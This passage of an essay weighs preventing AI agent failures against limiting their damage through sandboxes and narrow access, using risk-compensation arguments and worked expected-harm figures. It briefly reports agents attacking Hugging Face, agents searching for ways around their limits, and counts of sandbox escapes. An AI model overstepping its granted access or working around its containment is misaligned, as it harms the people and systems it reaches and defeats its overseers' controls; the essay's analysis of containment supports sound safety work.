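The argument is much stronger if an early failure would persuade people to stop. If everyone would give up on AI after losing $4 million in year two, a safety measure that prevented that loss would be a mistake. OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so early failures can change behavior, but companies have kept using agents.

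The certainty of failure also matters less than it seems. Williams and Yampolskiy discuss the point, made in research on accidents in complex systems, that an inevitable accident may not matter in practice if it probably won't happen until long after the system is out of use. A system that fails once in 10,000 years on average is bound to fail eventually, but has only about a 0.5 percent chance of failing in the next 50 years.

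Two readers raised other points in a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cappelen and colleagues. One accepted that the argument applied to their own safety proposals, but noted that people seem to be rushing ahead without any promising method of making AI safe. If so, withholding measures that prevent failures would not keep AI at a stage where its failures do less damage. The other objected that some safety advocates mainly want a pause, which would stop AI from becoming more powerful.

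The third step is the weakest for AI agents. Chalk helps a climber get higher, but a login that cannot open the customer database leaves the agent with less power when it fails. Cappelen and colleagues concede that providing handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because they would make a fall less likely and also give a falling climber something to grab. They don't object to ordinary measures to reduce damage either, unless these speed up the development of more powerful AI. Their argument therefore depends on risk compensation. It applies to a sandbox if the owner responds by giving the agent more dangerous access, but much less if the access stays the same.

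### Where the next effort should go

In practice, the next dollar should go to whichever removes more expected harm, preventing failures or limiting their damage. Suppose the company with $5,095,000 of expected harm could spend $100,000 on either better training that cuts the failure rate by 10 percent or narrower logins that cut *q* by 40 percent. The training would reduce expected harm by about $510,000 and the logins by about $2 million.

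As the limits on damage improve, tightening them further does less good relative to preventing failures. Once *q* has fallen to 0.1 percent, contained failures account for half of the remaining harm, which is about $200,000. Halving the failure rate would then save about $100,000, while halving *q* would save about $50,000. Progress on either also reduces how many dollars the other can save, just as falling crash rates reduced the savings from stronger airliner seats.

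Further work on containment usually does more good than further work on prevention when an agent has access that its work does not require, because removing that access takes little effort and barely reduces the agent's usefulness. The same is true when nobody has tried restoring the backups, or when one fault could mislead thousands of agents at once. Confirming a lower *q* also takes far fewer tests than confirming a lower failure rate.

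Preventing failures does more good than limiting damage when an agent does harm through access it needs and nobody can undo that harm. For example, an agent that writes to patients has to be able to send messages, and limiting how many it sends does not help a patient whose diagnosis goes to the wrong address. Prevention is also better when failures are common enough to measure and fix, when agents keep searching for ways around their limits, and when a failure would leave people unable to respond.

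A company can protect the gain from a safety improvement by deciding beforehand how much extra freedom the improvement will justify. If a better sandbox halves *q*, the company might allow 50% more tasks but no new access. It would then have 150 failures and 3.75 escapes, and its expected harm would still fall by about a quarter.

Sometimes a company can show neither that failures are rare enough nor that its limits are strong enough, given the damage a failure could do if it got past them. The only other factor the company can change is how many tasks it gives the agent, and for some jobs it should give the agent none.
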